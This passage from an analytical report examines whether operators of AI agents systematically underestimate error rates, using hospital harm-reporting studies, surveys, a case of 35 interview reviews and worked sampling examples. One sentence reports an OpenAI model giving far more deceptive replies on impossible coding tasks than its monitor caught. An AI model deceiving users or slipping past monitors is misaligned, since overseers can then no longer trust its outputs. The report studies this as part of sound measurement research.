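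The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) concluded that hospitals missed about half of the events. Of 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, 35% were there, and the inspectors couldn't tell for the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The later study also counted events found by other surveillance systems, so the increase from 14% to at least 35% doesn't show that staff now report more.

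Neither percentage applies directly to AI agents. Hospital staff have medical training, and their employers must track harm to receive Medicare payments. In the first study, most unreported events went unreported because staff didn't consider them reportable, whereas the user of an agent often doesn't know that anything went wrong. The closest parallel is in the later study, where TechTarget reports that staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness in 20% of the missed events.

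An operator that used the 14% anyway could get a badly wrong estimate. In the example above, dividing the 125 complaints by 0.14 gives about 890 wrong runs instead of 5,000.

The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, so an operator can't assume that customers will report the worst errors. Hospitals identified the events they did capture mostly by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). For an operator, the nearest equivalent to a record review is reading logs.

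An operator can also use the inspectors' method by taking the errors that experts have confirmed in a probability sample and checking how many of those runs drew a complaint. This measures the operator's own reporting rate, but it requires a fair number of errors. If none of 30 confirmed errors had drawn a complaint, the reporting rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

### Six proposed causes of underestimation

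| Proposed cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People don't notice errors | Measured in experiments | Doctors, radiologists and code reviewers missed many known errors |
| Operators count complaints | Measured in hospitals, roughly measured for one AI agent | Hospital reports captured 14% of harm, and interview tickets were fewer than critical failures |
| Operators read zero findings as a zero rate | Inferred from one case | A company summary showed 0.0% after 35 reviews |
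| Staff repair errors without counting them | Inferred | People check many agents' output before using it |
| Test sets are easier than live work | Measured in some cases, but some tests are harder | Agents passed tests and then failed in front of customers |
| Operators have incentives not to look | Asserted | An economic model, but no direct observation |

The 35 reviews come from micro1. In late August, the firm's summary showed a critical-failure rate of 0.0%, based on a still-incomplete batch of recordings. If the rate was still the 2.5% that Zhang and Esposito estimated for two weeks earlier, there was a 41% chance of finding no failures in 35 recordings. Finding none in 35 gives a 95% upper bound of 8.2% on the critical-failure rate. Zhang and Esposito don't say whether anyone at the firm believed the rate was actually zero.

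Small samples can make most operators underestimate their error rates even when their method is unbiased. Suppose many operators each have an error rate of 0.5%, and experts at each one correctly judge 100 random logs. About 61% of these operators will find no errors and report a rate of zero. The other 39% will report 1% or more, at least twice the true rate, so the estimates are still right on average.

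Operators may be undercounting errors because staff fix them without recording them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Engineers in Splunk's survey spend time double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer. If an engineer corrects a wrong diagnosis and moves on, the log may show only a completed run. An operator could look for such cases by comparing the agent's output with what staff finally used, although many differences will be matters of taste.

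In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure in front of customers within the past year. This shows that the tests missed something, but not that they understate the error rate by much. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of at least one error in 1,000 runs, if errors are independent, so almost every busy operator should have had a failure, and some of the other 39% may not have noticed theirs.

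A checklist can also miss a problem that is obvious to the person filling it in. When an experimental version of the interviewing agent got worse, the reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but scores on the detailed checklist barely changed. Other tests, however, are harder than live work. An OpenAI model gave far more deceptive replies on impossible coding tasks than its monitor flagged in ordinary use.

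The hardest cause to test is an incentive not to look for errors. In Zhang and Esposito's economic model, a firm that cannot act on an evaluation's findings gains nothing from the evaluation but still has to pay for it. An understaffed operator would therefore have a rational reason not to look, but this is a deduction, and micro1 spent $7,806 a month on reviewers' pay even though findings arrived about every two weeks and engineers released major changes only three times in five months. VentureBeat's respondents don't seem keen to avoid checking either. Between July and August, the share of agent deployers who expected to keep human approval of changes for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

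Unclear responsibility could also lead operators to underestimate their error rates, even if they have no motive to do so. If 38% of organisations haven't settled who monitors their AI, some of them may have nobody whose job is to count errors. A company that is reluctant to publish a bad error rate, however, may still know it quite accurately.

### Are the underestimates systematic?

Operators systematically underestimate their error rates if their estimates tend to be too low across companies, for recurring reasons. Showing this requires taking a range of operators and comparing each one's own estimate with an independent audit.

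Zhang and Esposito come closest to such a comparison. The firm's figure was 0.0% and theirs was 2.5%, but the two figures refer to different weeks, and theirs isn't from an independent audit because they reanalysed ratings from the firm's own reviewers. Raw failure rates ranged from zero to 11.1% between batches, so a manager who saw only the worst batch would instead have thought the agent much less reliable than it was.

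A change of reviewers also made the improvement in the agent's quality score look smaller than it was. From late May, a second reviewer scored about half of each batch and gave those interviews much lower quality scores than the first reviewer gave to others from the same batches. The raw average quality score therefore showed almost no trend from March to August, although the adjusted score rose substantially. The second reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, flagging 2.0% of recordings compared with the first reviewer's 5.0%, which made the fall in critical failures look larger than it was.

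Whether an operator overestimates or underestimates its error rate depends largely on how it counts errors. The table applies different counting methods to the running example, where the true rate is 0.5%. The rows on complaints use the invented assumptions from above, with one in 1,000 correct runs drawing a complaint.

| What the operator counts | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Everything the model grader flags | 2.29% |
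| Errors found by experts who read random logs, miss 30% and never flag a correct run | 0.35% |
| Flagged runs that experts confirm as wrong | 0.30% |
| All recorded complaints | 0.11% |
| Recorded complaints that turn out to be justified | 0.0125% |

Four of the five methods give a rate that is too low. The fifth, counting raw flags, gives more than four times the true rate because it includes false alarms. This overcounting may be common, since half of the 31 builders who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate agents use model graders. But in the teams they interviewed, people always reviewed some of the graders' work, which could reduce the overcounting.

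Strict automatic checks can inflate the count in the same way. The official checks in AgentRewardBench, for example, rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. An operator whose checks were that strict would report an error rate of at least 44% for an agent that almost never made a mistake. But Dobi and colleagues found that most false alarms at Pinterest concerned borderline material, so an inflated count can still reflect something users would dislike.

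The claim is therefore well supported for operators that count only confirmed errors and don't adjust for the ones they missed. They will underestimate on average, because people and models both miss errors and users don't report them all. The evidence doesn't establish that operators in general systematically underestimate their error rates. The surveys don't show how many operators use each method, and many of those who told Splunk they can't measure quality may have no estimate at all.
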